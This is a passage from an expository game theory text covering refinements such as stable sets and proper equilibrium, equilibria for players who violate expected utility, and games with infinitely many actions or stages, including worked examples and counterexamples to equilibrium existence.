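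After entry, each player should show heads with probability 1/2, so going in is worth 0 and player 1 takes Out. Now add an option for player 1 after entry that pays the Out payoffs with probability α and shows heads otherwise. This option again duplicates a mixture of existing plans, so the reduced normal form stays the same. But in the only equilibrium of the new subgame, player 2 shows heads with probability

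(4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α).

If α = 1/2, for example, player 2 shows heads with probability 5/12, and player 1's expected payoff from going in is 1/3. Player 1 still takes Out, but player 2's plan depends on α, which does not appear in the reduced normal form. No single plan for player 2 can satisfy both backward induction and invariance for every α.

Kohlberg and Mertens therefore let a solution be a set of equilibria. In this game, Out is player 1's best choice whenever player 2 would show heads with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so the solution can include all of these plans for player 2. They call a closed set of equilibria stable if every game altered slightly by making players commit small mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property.

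This first definition had flaws. Hillas and Kohlberg mention a game, due to Faruk Gul, in which a stable set does not give the outcome of the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Mertens later proposed a stronger definition. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) requires that each solution contain an equilibrium satisfying a strong form of backward induction, and that adding irrelevant strategies or players not affect the solutions. It shows that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, every solution that meets these requirements contains a stable set.

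Invariance conflicts with subgame perfection even in games with perfect information. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Mertens in which the only subgame perfect equilibrium has player 1 ending the game at the first move. They add two lotteries that duplicate existing mixtures, then rearrange the tree. In the new game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium has player 2 ending the game. Both players get 0 in either equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that the solution to the original game must include much more than its subgame perfect equilibrium. Someone more confident in backward induction might instead take the example as a reason to reject invariance.

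### Proper equilibrium

An idea that Myerson introduced in 1978, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, partly reconciles the two sides. The idea is that players sometimes make mistakes, but are much less likely to make a mistake that loses them more expected payoff than one that loses them less.

For a small number ε, a profile of mixed strategies is ε-proper if

- every pure strategy has a positive probability, and
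- whenever a player's strategy s pays less than another strategy s′ against the other players' mixed strategies, the probability of s is at most ε times the probability of s′.

A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. Selten had already proposed a weaker condition, called normal-form perfect equilibrium when applied to the table. It requires only that every inferior strategy have probability at most ε, however much payoff the player loses by choosing it. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium, that every proper equilibrium is perfect, and that every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

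Either condition leaves only the equilibrium (In, SF) in the entry game. If In has a positive probability, SF is strictly the incumbent's best plan, so the other three plans must have very small probabilities. The entrant then prefers In.

The two conditions give different results in an example by the game theorist Eric van Damme, which Hillas and Kohlberg discuss:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
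| U | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The profile (Out, R) is a Nash equilibrium, since U would give player 1 only 1 and D would give 0. It is also normal-form perfect, because if player 1 plays D by mistake with probability ε and U with probability ε², player 2 prefers R, which does better against D. But D is a worse mistake than U, so in an ε-proper profile D has at most ε times the probability of U. Player 2 then prefers L and player 1 prefers U, so the only proper equilibrium is (U, L).

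Two different trees have this reduced normal form. In one, player 1 first chooses between Out and In, and after In chooses between U and D. Player 2 then moves without knowing whether player 1 chose U or D. In the subgame after In, U is better than D against both L and R, so player 2 chooses L and the only subgame perfect equilibrium is (U, L). In the other tree, player 1 first decides whether to play U and, if not, chooses between D and Out. Player 2 again can't tell U from D. The only subgame is the whole game, so the Nash equilibrium (Out, R) is subgame perfect. Player 1 has the same three options in both trees and learns nothing between the two decisions, but the order of those decisions changes which equilibria are subgame perfect.

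Proper equilibrium avoids this problem. Van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a normal form is quasi-perfect in every tree with that normal form. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player's choice at every information set is best when the other players might make small mistakes and the player expects to make none. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. A proper equilibrium found from the table is therefore subgame perfect in any tree that produces the table. For example, (In, SF) is subgame perfect in both the original entry game and the version with sealed envelopes.

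*How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1997) states that the converse also holds, which makes the two conditions equivalent: if an equilibrium is quasi-perfect in all the trees that share a normal form, it is a proper equilibrium of that normal form. Hillas and Kohlberg explain that this equivalence requires the same sequence of small mistakes to work in every tree. If the mistakes can differ from tree to tree, an equilibrium can be quasi-perfect in all of them without being proper.

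Proper equilibrium also fails Kohlberg and Mertens's version of invariance. In their example with Out, T and B, the profile (Out, R) is proper. Against R, T gives player 1 less than B does, so T is the less likely mistake and player 2 prefers R. Now add X as a row of its own. It gives player 1 1.5 against R and becomes the most likely mistake. Against X, player 2 gets 0.25 more from L than from R. R is better by 4 against B, but B has at most ε times the probability of X, so L is better overall when ε is below 1/16. (Out, R) is then no longer proper, even though X duplicates a mixture that player 1 already had.

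### What programs compute

The table is often too large to write out, so researchers have looked for ways to compute these equilibria from the tree. Hou and colleagues published a sequence-form method in 2025 that finds a normal-form perfect equilibrium in games with any number of players and perfect recall. It adds logarithmic terms to the payoffs, which keep the probability of every sequence of actions above zero. It then follows an equilibrium of this altered game as the added terms shrink to zero, and the limit is a normal-form perfect equilibrium of the original game.

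A normal-form perfect equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. In the tree where player 1 first chooses between Out and In, (Out, R) is normal-form perfect but fails backward induction. Partly for this reason, *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) focuses on quasi-perfect equilibrium and on perfect equilibria defined directly on the tree. To find a subgame perfect equilibrium from the normal form, one can look for a proper equilibrium.

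In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a proper equilibrium of a tree's normal form is in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium. The question had been open since 2008. Proper equilibria had seemed harder to compute because the standard method ranks all of a player's plans by their payoffs. The new method ranks individual actions instead.

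The incumbent in the entry game shows how this can work. Suppose the entrant comes in. Sharing when demand is Low costs the incumbent 0.5 on average, and fighting when demand is High costs it 1. We can let the incumbent make the cheaper mistake with probability ε and the costlier one with probability ε², independently of each other. The probabilities of its four plans are then approximately:

| Plan | Average payoff after entry | Probability |
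|---|---|---|
| SF | 3.5 | 1 |
| SS | 3 | ε |
| FF | 2.5 | ε² |
| FS | 2 | ε³ |

Each plan has about ε times the probability of the next better one, which satisfies the definition after a small adjustment to ε. With thirty levels of demand, we would have to rank thirty possible mistakes instead of more than a billion plans. Independent mistakes don't always put the plans in the right order, since two small mistakes together can lower the player's payoff more than one large mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that we can then correct the order by shifting probability between plans, without changing how often the player makes each mistake.

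Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently found a related way to use the sequence form. They value each sequence of a player's actions by the most the player can get from a plan that includes it, and require sequences with lower values to be much less likely. Their programs then follow a path of equilibria to a proper one, as in their earlier method for perfect equilibria. Checking an answer can be harder than finding one, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to verify that a given profile is a proper equilibrium, even in a two-player game.

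## When players do not maximise expected utility

All the methods so far, from the normal form to proper equilibrium, rank lotteries by their average utility. This is valid for players whose preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The axiom that people most often violate is independence, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses a player's preference between them. Without it, three steps we have used can fail:

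- replacing a chance move with the average of what follows it
- treating a plan made in advance as equal to the choices a player would make along the way
- merging successive chance moves into one by multiplying their probabilities

The one-deviation proof, for example, relied on the best action in a subgame not depending on the rest of the tree or on the probability of reaching the subgame. If a player's preferences violate independence, the best action can depend on either.

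### One choice in two stages

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between a larger, less likely prize and a smaller, more likely one. The prizes were hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was roughly a typical family's monthly income. Here are three of their problems:

| Problem | Subjects | Chose the chance of 4,000 | Chose 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
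| 4,000 with probability 0.80, or 3,000 for certain | 95 | 20% | 80% |
| 4,000 with probability 0.20, or 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 95 | 65% | 35% |
| Two stages: a 0.25 chance of reaching the choice in the first row | 141 | 22% | 78% |

If winning nothing has utility 0, an expected utility maximiser picks the certain 3,000 in the first problem when u(3,000) is more than 0.8 · u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives the condition for picking 3,000 in the second problem, so nobody who maximises expected utility should switch. But most people chose 3,000 in the first problem and 4,000 in the second, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

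The two-stage problem is a one-player game with a chance move. A player who plans to take 3,000 gets it with probability 0.25, and one who plans to gamble gets 4,000 with probability 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. These are the lotteries of the second problem, so the two-stage game has the same normal form as that problem. Yet people chose almost exactly as they did in the first problem, as if the first stage did not exist. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect and attributed it to people ignoring what their options have in common.

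The subjects had to choose before learning the result of the first stage, so they did not change their minds after surviving it. They treated the same probabilities differently because of how the problem described them.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, studied such choices with real money. They split the reasoning that connects the first problem to the second into four principles and tested each one. Only timing independence failed, which requires people to make the same choice whether they commit before the chance move or decide after it. This differs from the failure in the two-stage problem above, where people committed in advance.

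*When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment that gave the same people several versions of these choices. More than a quarter of them satisfied independence but violated two of the principles for choices over time. So we can't assume that someone who obeys expected utility theory in simple choices between lotteries will also obey it in a game tree.

### A player who weights probabilities

It helps to have a definite set of preferences that produces the common ratio effect. Suppose a player values a chance p of winning an amount x, and otherwise nothing, at

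x · w(p), where w(p) = (p + p²)/2.

This is an example of the theory Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, in which people weight probabilities instead of taking the utility of money. A certain prize has weight 1, but a probability of 0.8 has weight w(0.8) = 0.72. The gamble on 4,000 is therefore worth 2,880, and the player takes the certain 3,000. In the second problem, w(0.25) = 0.15625 and w(0.2) = 0.12, so the gamble on 3,000 is worth 468.75 and the gamble on 4,000 is worth 480. The player now chooses the gamble on 4,000.

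The two-stage version has two possible answers. If the player multiplies the probabilities, the values are again 468.75 and 480, and the player gambles. If the player works backwards, the gamble in the second stage is worth 2,880, and a 0.25 chance of 2,880 is worth 450, which is less than 468.75. The player therefore takes 3,000, as most subjects did.

When a lottery has more than two results, we start with the worst amount and add each step up to a better one, multiplied by the weight of the probability of getting at least that much. We can apply this to the entry game if its payoffs are sums of money. Suppose that High demand has probability 0.45 and the incumbent plays SF. The worst result of coming in is −2, and High demand adds 8 to it, so In is worth

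−2 + 8 · w(0.45) = −2 + 8 × 0.32625 = 0.61.

Out is worth 1, so the entrant stays out.

Now add a chance move at the start. The entrant has applied for a permit, which it gets with probability 1/4. A refusal costs it 2, the same as a fight. If the entrant has to choose a plan before it hears the result, and multiplies the probabilities, the plans are worth

- Out: −2 + 3 · w(0.25) = −1.53
- In: −2 + 8 · w(0.25 × 0.45) = −1.50

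and it plans to come in. Backward induction, which takes the decision after the permit as a fresh start, makes the entrant stay out. The tree and the table now give different answers even though there is only one decision to make and nobody has learned anything unexpected. A risk-neutral entrant would choose In either way.

This entrant's behaviour depends on whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute. A naive entrant plans to come in, gets the permit and then stays out. A sophisticated entrant foresees that it would stay out, so it doesn't make the plan. A resolute entrant makes the plan and carries it out, even though by then it prefers Out.

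The same gap affects Harsanyi's method for games with private information, where chance deals each player a type. The method relies on a player choosing the same plan before and after learning their type. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) excludes such games because this condition generally fails without the independence axiom.

### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Is there anything wrong with preferences like these, or are they just unusual? Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued that anyone who behaves consistently in decision trees must satisfy independence. A decision tree is a one-player game with chance moves. Instead of assuming that the player has preferences, Hammond starts from a rule that names one or more acceptable actions at every decision in every possible finite tree. The rule has to meet two further conditions,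 which Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates:

- Consistency: the rule prescribes the same actions in a subtree whether we treat it as part of a larger tree or as a tree by itself.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same set of lotteries available, the rule leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

The three problems in the table are enough to show the core of the proof. The second stage of the two-stage problem is the first problem, so by consistency someone who takes the certain 3,000 in the first problem must also take it in that stage. The two-stage problem offers the same lotteries as the one-stage problem with probabilities 0.20 and 0.25, so by consequentialism the person must choose 3,000 in the one-stage problem too. Replacing the 3,000 and the gamble with any two lotteries, the 0.25 with any positive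 probability, and the first-stage outcome of nothing with a third lottery gives the independence axiom.

Hammond proves that the conditions also imply a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, but they do not quite imply expected utility. A player might rank lotteries by the probability of the best result and use the probability of the second-best only to break ties. This satisfies independence, but no utility function represents it, because no increase in the chance of the second-best result can make up for even a tiny loss in the chance of the best. Expected utility follows if we also require that the rule not jump when probabilities change slightly. Hammond also removes zero-probability branches before applying the conditions, which avoids the difficulty we met with subgames reached with probability zero.

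The theorem concerns behaviour. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) is a post that summarises the 1988 paper in plain language. In response, Anthony DiGiovanni made the useful objection that the theorem shows we can describe a consistent person's choices by a complete ranking, not that the person should have one in mind when deciding. Hammond's rule always makes at least one option acceptable, so it can't distinguish a person who finds two options equally good from one who can't compare them.

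Hammond thinks that people who violate the conditions risk abandoning their plans even when nothing unforeseen has happened. He compares this with the equilibria that Selten rejected because they were not subgame perfect.

### Risks already borne

The best-known reply is Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Machina rejects the condition that a player should treat a subtree as a fresh start. (Economists often call this condition "consequentialism", which is confusing because it corresponds to what Hammond calls consistency.) A player whose preferences violate independence cares about the whole lottery, including the parts that did not happen. Requiring such a player to ignore those parts halfway through the tree amounts to assuming independence again.

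Suppose someone is indifferent between two prizes, X and Y, but would rather toss a coin for them than receive either. The coin comes up heads, which gives them X. If they made the choice afresh, they would prefer to toss again, and would go on tossing for ever. On Machina's view, they take X because they have already had the coin toss they wanted. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes his view that a risk a player has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed".

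An entrant who thinks this way enters once it has the permit. It still values its options as parts of the lottery it faced at the start, which included a 3/4 risk of refusal. So it never wants to revise its plan, because any change after the chance move amounts to having chosen a different plan in advance, and it would have chosen that plan if it had been better.

Hammond answers such arguments by putting whatever matters into the description of the consequences. If the risk the entrant ran affects how it feels about staying out, staying out after a risky application is a different consequence from staying out after a safe one. The conditions then hold, but they rule out much less, and Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can add consequences without limit. The dispute is then about which consequences to allow. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018)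 argues, much as Machina does, that if a person's attitudes to risky prospects are part of what they value for its own sake, we can't show that their choices over time are irrational.

Gul and Lantto look for a middle position. They accept that past risk can affect a choice, but they restrict how. Suppose a player considers a lottery p best at the start, and later reaches a decision where p is still available and every other option was also available at the start. The player can't be disappointed, since the best option is still there, or elated, since nothing new has appeared. So p should still be an acceptable choice.

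They prove that for players with continuous preferences who prefer more money to less and stick to their plans, this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, a weaker form of independence under which a player who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. It is also equivalent to being able to solve a tree one decision at a time. For example, if someone thinks "drive if it rains, cycle if it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny" are both best, then "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny" must also be best. Backward induction in its usual form still doesn't work, because the utilities used to compare the options may depend on the rest of the tree.

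The entrant that weights probabilities fails this test because, when it is indifferent between two lotteries that pay different amounts, it generally likes a mixture of them less than either one.

### When no Nash equilibrium exists

A dislike of mixtures is also a problem for Nash equilibrium, since Nash's existence proof relies on mixtures of best replies being best replies too. Crawford shows what happens if they are not, using a game of the following kind. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right at the same time. The table shows what player 2 pays player 1:

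| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | $1 |

There is no pure equilibrium. If both players are risk neutral, player 1 plays Top with probability 1/3 and player 2 plays Left with probability 1/3.

Now let player 1 weight probabilities as before. If q is the probability of Left, Top is worth 2 · w(q) and Bottom is worth w(1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.372, and both are then worth 0.511. But if player 1 tosses a coin between Top and Bottom, the chance of winning something is 1/2 and the chance of winning $2 is 0.186, so the coin toss is worth

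1 × w(0.5) + 1 × w(0.186) = 0.375 + 0.110 = 0.485.

Player 1 prefers either pure strategy to the coin toss, and a similar calculation applies to any other mixture and any q. Player 2 therefore faces a pure strategy and replies with a pure strategy, which gives player 1 a reason to switch, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

The evidence Crawford cites on how common such players are is divided. Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a mixture of the two. In 45% of cases, the ranking violated independence. Of these violations, 59% showed a taste for mixing, for example by placing the mixture above both lotteries, and 41% showed a dislike of it. Three later experiments also found a roughly even split. A taste for mixing does not prevent an equilibrium from existing, but it does create the problem of the person who wants to toss the coin again.

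Crawford's solution is to reinterpret each player's probabilities as the other player's beliefs. In an equilibrium in beliefs, every strategy that the other player thinks possible has to be a best reply. Player 1 may know that they will play Top, as long as player 2 doesn't. In the game above, player 2 believes that Top has probability 1/3, and player 1 believes that Left has probability 0.372. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game if the players' preferences are continuous, and it coincides with Nash equilibrium if nobody dislikes mixing. This interpretation also answers the complaint that business people don't toss coins to make decisions.

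Only player 2's probabilities differ from those of the risk-neutral game, because player 1's attitude to risk determines how player 2 must appear to behave. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) shows that a known result about what players must know to reach an equilibrium in beliefs extends from expected utility to a large class of other preferences.

### The order of the coin tosses

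So far, player 1 has merged the two players' random choices into a single lottery by multiplying their probabilities. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, ask what happens if players instead work backwards, replacing each later lottery with the certain amount it is worth to them. The order in which a player thinks of the random choices then matters, even though the two players move simultaneously.

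Suppose player 1 treats their own coin toss as coming first. Whether it selects Top or Bottom, player 1 then faces a lottery worth 0.511, so the coin toss is also worth 0.511. Player 1 is therefore willing to randomise, and the game has a Nash equilibrium in which Top has probability 1/3 and Left has probability 0.372.

If player 1 thinks of player 2's choice as coming first, the value of mixing changes. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if Top has probability 1/3. Left then gives player 1 a 1/3 chance of $2, worth 0.444, and Right gives a 2/3 chance of $1, worth 0.556. When Left has probability 0.372, the mixture is worth 0.501, again less than 0.511. No other probability of Left makes mixing player 1's best choice, so there is no Nash equilibrium.

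Dekel and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if all players think of their own random choice as coming first. If they think of it as coming second, the usual existence proof works only for players who maximise expected utility, and it remains open whether another proof could work without that assumption. The paper also shows that the two ways of thinking lead to the same equilibria in every game only under expected utility. The normal form is therefore an incomplete description of a game between other kinds of players. We can't put one number in each cell and average the cells, and even if we write out the full lottery in every cell, we still have to say how the players combine the lotteries.

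### Subgame perfection with borne risks

Machina's approach makes players carry out their plans, but it conflicts with subgame perfection. Suppose an official decides whether to grant the entrant a permit. The official gets 1 if the entrant receives a permit and stays out, 0 after a refusal, and −1 if the entrant receives a permit and enters. The rest of the game is as before, so an entrant that treats its decision as a fresh start stays out. By backward induction, the official grants the permit.

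For an entrant that takes account of borne risk, the best action depends on how likely the permit was. The values of the two plans show that In is better if the probability was below about 0.43, and Out is better if it was above. This gives two equilibria:

- The entrant expects to get the permit and plans to stay out, and the official grants it.
- The entrant expects a refusal, except perhaps by a rare mistake, and plans to come in if it does get the permit. The official therefore refuses.

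The plan to come in looks like the empty threats in the entry game's Nash equilibria, but this entrant would carry it out. Because it expected to be refused, it prefers In when the permit arrives. We can't test the plan by solving the part of the tree after the permit separately, since the entrant's preferences there depend on the rest of the tree.

Dekel and colleagues give an example of this kind, with one expected utility maximiser and one player who is not, in what is essentially a game of perfect information. All three of the game's equilibria survive small mistakes by the players. Dekel and colleagues conclude that subgame perfection conflicts with Machina's approach. An alternative, which they trace to Karni and Safra, keeps each player's preferences the same at every stage and lets players consider only strategies they would be willing to carry out. This approach again requires betweenness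 to guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

### Random and averaged payoffs in experiments

Experimenters can test the averaging step in a game by paying some subjects random amounts and others the averages. Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*. Players could see what their opponents had done, so they didn't have to infer it from the random payoffs.

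Random payoffs still changed how people played, in opposite directions depending on the setting. When pairs played the game repeatedly, random payoffs made them much worse at learning to cooperate. When subjects met a new opponent each time, cooperation normally declined with experience, and random payoffs slowed the decline.

Bereby-Meyer and Roth explain both results by the speed of learning. People learn more slowly which action earns more when the link between actions and rewards is noisy, and in the repeated game a slow learner also makes cooperation less rewarding for the other player. This explanation does not require risk aversion or a violation of independence. Subjects who rank lotteries by expected payoff could still play the two games differently, because they have to learn from experience the average payoffs that they could have read from a table at the start.

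## Games with infinitely many actions or stages

The trees so far have all had finitely many histories, but many games have infinitely many. A firm may be able to charge any price, demand may take any value in a range, and two firms may compete year after year with no fixed end. The definitions of Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection carry over to such games, but the calculations need more care, and some of the games have no equilibrium.

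### Demand on a continuous scale

Suppose that chance draws demand θ from the numbers between 0 and 1, with no part of the range more likely than another. Let θ = 0 give the entry game's payoffs for Low demand and θ = 1 those for High demand, with straight lines in between:

| | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 + 4θ | 1 + 4θ |
| Fight | −2 | 2 + θ |

The incumbent does better by sharing when θ is above 1/3. Any single value of θ has probability zero, so we can't multiply and add probabilities as we did for a finite tree. The sum over endings becomes an integral. The entrant's expected utility from coming in is

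∫ from 1/3 to 1 of (2 + 4θ) dθ − 2 × 1/3 = 28/9 − 6/9 = 22/9 ≈ 2.44,

which is more than the 1 it gets from staying out.

Any particular θ has probability zero, so Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict what the incumbent does there, but subgame perfection requires the better action. For some of its results, *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (He and Sun, 2020) weakens this requirement to optimal play after almost all outcomes of the chance moves, meaning all except a set with probability zero.

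A second difficulty is that some strategies leave expected utility undefined. The incumbent's plan is now a set of demand levels at which it shares, and the entrant's expected utility depends on the length of that set. Giuseppe Vitali showed in 1905 that some sets of numbers have no length. If the incumbent shared exactly when θ fell in such a set, its plan would be complete, but the entrant's expected utility from entering would be undefined. Game theorists exclude these plans by requiring strategies to be measurable, which means roughly that the probability of each action is defined.

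When strategies are measurable, He and Sun build the outcome distribution one stage at a time. They start with probability 1 on the current history, use the strategies and the chance probabilities to get a distribution over histories one stage longer, and repeat. If the game never ends, exactly one distribution over infinite histories agrees with all of these finite-stage distributions. A player's payoff is the integral of their utility over that distribution.

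If the entry game is played every year forever and the entrant always comes in, any particular infinite sequence of High and Low demand has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × … = 0, so the probabilities of individual plays can't add up to 1. We need the stages to assign probabilities to finite beginnings instead. For example, the set of all plays that begin with three years of High demand has probability 1/8. The probabilities of all finite beginnings are enough to determine the probability distribution over infinite plays.

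### Games with no last move

Backward induction starts from the last moves, which an endless game doesn't have. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014) gives a one-player example. In each period t = 1, 2, …, the player may stop, for a payoff of 1 − 1/t, or continue. A player who never stops gets 0. Stopping a period later always gives a higher payoff, and never stopping is worse than stopping in any period after the first. No plan is best, so the game doesn't even have a Nash equilibrium.

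The one-deviation property can fail too. In another of their one-player games, the player chooses L or R in every period and gets 1 if they choose L infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. If the player plans to always choose R, changing one action leaves the payoff at 0 in every subgame, so no single deviation is profitable. But the plan isn't optimal, because always choosing L gives 1.

The proof for finite games takes a better strategy with the fewest possible changes and undoes the last one. It fails here because every better strategy has infinitely many changes, so there is no last one to undo. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* splits the test into two conditions. Each action must be best given the values of what follows it, and each value must equal the value of the history that the chosen action leads to. The same failure occurs if we give every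 history in the L and R game a value of 1. Always choosing R then satisfies both conditions, but the player never receives the 1.

The standard remedy is to assume continuity at infinity, which requires that distant events matter little to payoffs. Let w(T) be the largest difference in any player's payoff between two plays that are identical before stage T. A game is continuous at infinity if w(T) goes to zero as T grows. In the L and R game, w(T) is 1 for every T, so the condition fails.

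Games with discounting satisfy the condition. Suppose the incumbent plays the entry game every year and values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff now. Its payoff in any year is between 1 and 8, so two plays that agree for the first T years differ in total by at most

7 × 0.9^T / (1 − 0.9) = 70 × 0.9^T.

That is about 0.36 after 50 years and 0.002 after 100.

This restores the one-deviation property. If some strategy gains g over the original in a subgame, we can choose T so large that everything from stage T on is worth less than g/2. A strategy that follows the deviation before stage T and the original from then on still gains more than g/2. It differs from the original in only finitely many stages, so the earlier argument applies.

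We can use the property to check an equilibrium that backward induction could never find. Suppose the incumbent faces a new entrant each year, and every entrant sees what happened before. Consider these plans:

- Entrants stay out as long as the incumbent has never shared, and the incumbent fights anyone who comes in.
- Once the incumbent has shared, everyone plays (In, SF) in every later year.

The only change that raises this year's payoff is to share when a competitor has come in and demand is High. If next year's payoffs count δ times as much as this year's, fighting gives 3 now and 8 in every later year, while sharing gives 5 now and 3.5 in every later year. Fighting is at least as good if 4.5 · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 4/13, or about 0.31. Staying out is then part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the last year is known, even if it is a million years away, backward induction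 gives (In, SF) every year. The puzzle of the chain-store game therefore depends on the competitors knowing which city comes last.

### Settling for almost the best

When no best plan exists, we can look for one that is nearly best. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and a subgame perfect ε-equilibrium meets this requirement in every subgame. In the stopping game, if the player plans to stop in period 100, or immediately if play has reached a later period, no other plan can improve the player's payoff by more than 0.01.

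Flesch and colleagues settled an open question by showing that even this can fail. In their game, Alice and Bob play for infinitely many stages, and whoever has the move decides who has it next. If Alice eventually keeps it for good, Alice gets −1 and Bob gets 2. If Bob eventually keeps it for good, Alice gets −2 and Bob gets 1. If neither ever keeps it for good, both get 0.

Suppose the game had an exact subgame perfect equilibrium. Bob can secure at least 1 by keeping the move for good whenever he has it. If Alice were unlikely ever to keep the move for good, Bob could average 1 only by nearly always doing so himself, and Alice would rather keep the move and get −1. So there is always a substantial chance that Alice will keep the move for good, and one of them is therefore certain to do so eventually. It must be Alice, because she can secure −1 whenever she has the move. Bob then gets 2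 by handing the move over, so he never keeps it for good. But then Alice can pass it back every time and get 0 instead of −1, which contradicts the equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every subgame perfect ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/7.

This game has no chance moves, and each player has only two actions at a time. The difficulty comes entirely from payoffs that depend on the infinitely distant future. Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1983 that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many actions that is continuous at infinity.

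### Ties when actions are continuous

A continuum of actions causes a different problem, even in a short game. Suppose again that the entry game's payoffs are money. The entrant is in, demand is Low, and the entrant can offer to pay the incumbent any amount y between 0 and 4 for sharing. Sharing gives the incumbent 1 + y and fighting gives it 2, so it shares if y is above 1, fights if y is below 1, and is indifferent if y is 1.

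If the incumbent would fight at y = 1, the entrant has no best offer, because for any offer above 1, a slightly smaller one still above 1 is better. If the incumbent would share at y = 1, the entrant offers 1 and the game has an equilibrium. In a finite game, backward induction works however we break ties. Here it works only if the incumbent shares at y = 1, as it does at offers just above 1.

In games with perfect information and no chance moves, ties can always be broken so that a pure subgame perfect equilibrium exists if payoffs vary continuously with the actions and each player chooses from a closed and bounded set that varies continuously with earlier play. He and Sun list several proofs of this result, from the 1980s onwards.

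### How chance removes the equilibrium

With chance moves, the behaviour we need to copy at the tie may be a lottery, which no single action can reproduce. He and Sun credit Harris, Reny and Robson (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, with a four-stage game with perfect information that has no pure subgame perfect equilibrium. The following game about a licence, which also has four stages, shows how this can happen:

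1. Firm 1 spends an amount a between 0 and 1 on research into which firm should get the licence.
2. Firm 2 sees a and spends an amount b between 0 and 1.
3. Chance draws the research finding x, spread evenly between −(a + b) and a + b.
4. An official sees everything and licenses one firm. The official gets x from licensing firm 1 and −x from licensing firm 2.

The licence is worth 2 to either firm, and each firm pays for its own research.

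We work backwards. The official licenses firm 1 if x is positive and firm 2 if x is negative. If either firm spends anything, x is 0 with probability zero, and each firm gets the licence half the time. Their expected payoffs are 1 − a and 1 − b, so each wants to spend as little as possible. If neither spends anything, x is 0 for certain and the official is indifferent.

A pure strategy for the official names one firm in that case. Suppose the official names firm 1. If firm 1 has spent nothing, firm 2 gets 0 by spending nothing and 1 − b by spending b > 0, so it has no best reply, because there is no smallest positive b. Suppose instead that the official names firm 2. If firm 1 spends nothing, firm 2 also spends nothing and gets the licence, so firm 1 gets 0. Firm 1 would get 1 − a by spending a small a > 0, so it has no best choice, for the same reason. The game therefore has no pure subgame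 perfect equilibrium.

As spending falls towards zero, the result approaches an even lottery over the two firms. If the official reproduces this lottery by tossing a coin when x = 0, each firm gets 1 by spending nothing, and the game has an equilibrium.

If the firms can spend only whole cents of a dollar, a pure equilibrium also exists, in which the official names firm 2 in a tie, firm 1 spends one cent, and firm 2 spends nothing. A modeller who uses such a grid will always find an equilibrium, but may not notice that it depends on the grid spacing.

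### A game with no equilibrium at all

A game with perfect information and chance moves may have no subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed strategies and under continuity conditions. Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, had stated that games with perfect information have such an equilibrium, and even a pure one, under continuity conditions that allowed for chance moves. The four-stage game of 1995 disproved the claim about pure strategies, but the 1995 article still held that an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists. Luttmer and Mariotti (2003), in a comment on the article, disproved that too with a five-stage game.

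Players 1 and 2 choose numbers a₁ and then a₂ between 0 and 1. Chance draws x, spread evenly between −(2 − a₁ − a₂) and 2 − a₁ − a₂. Player 3 then chooses D, which ends the game, or U, after which player 4 chooses u or d. Players 1 and 2 get:

| Play | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | a₁ | 2a₂ |
| U, then u | 2a₁ | a₂ |
| U, then d | 0 | 0 |

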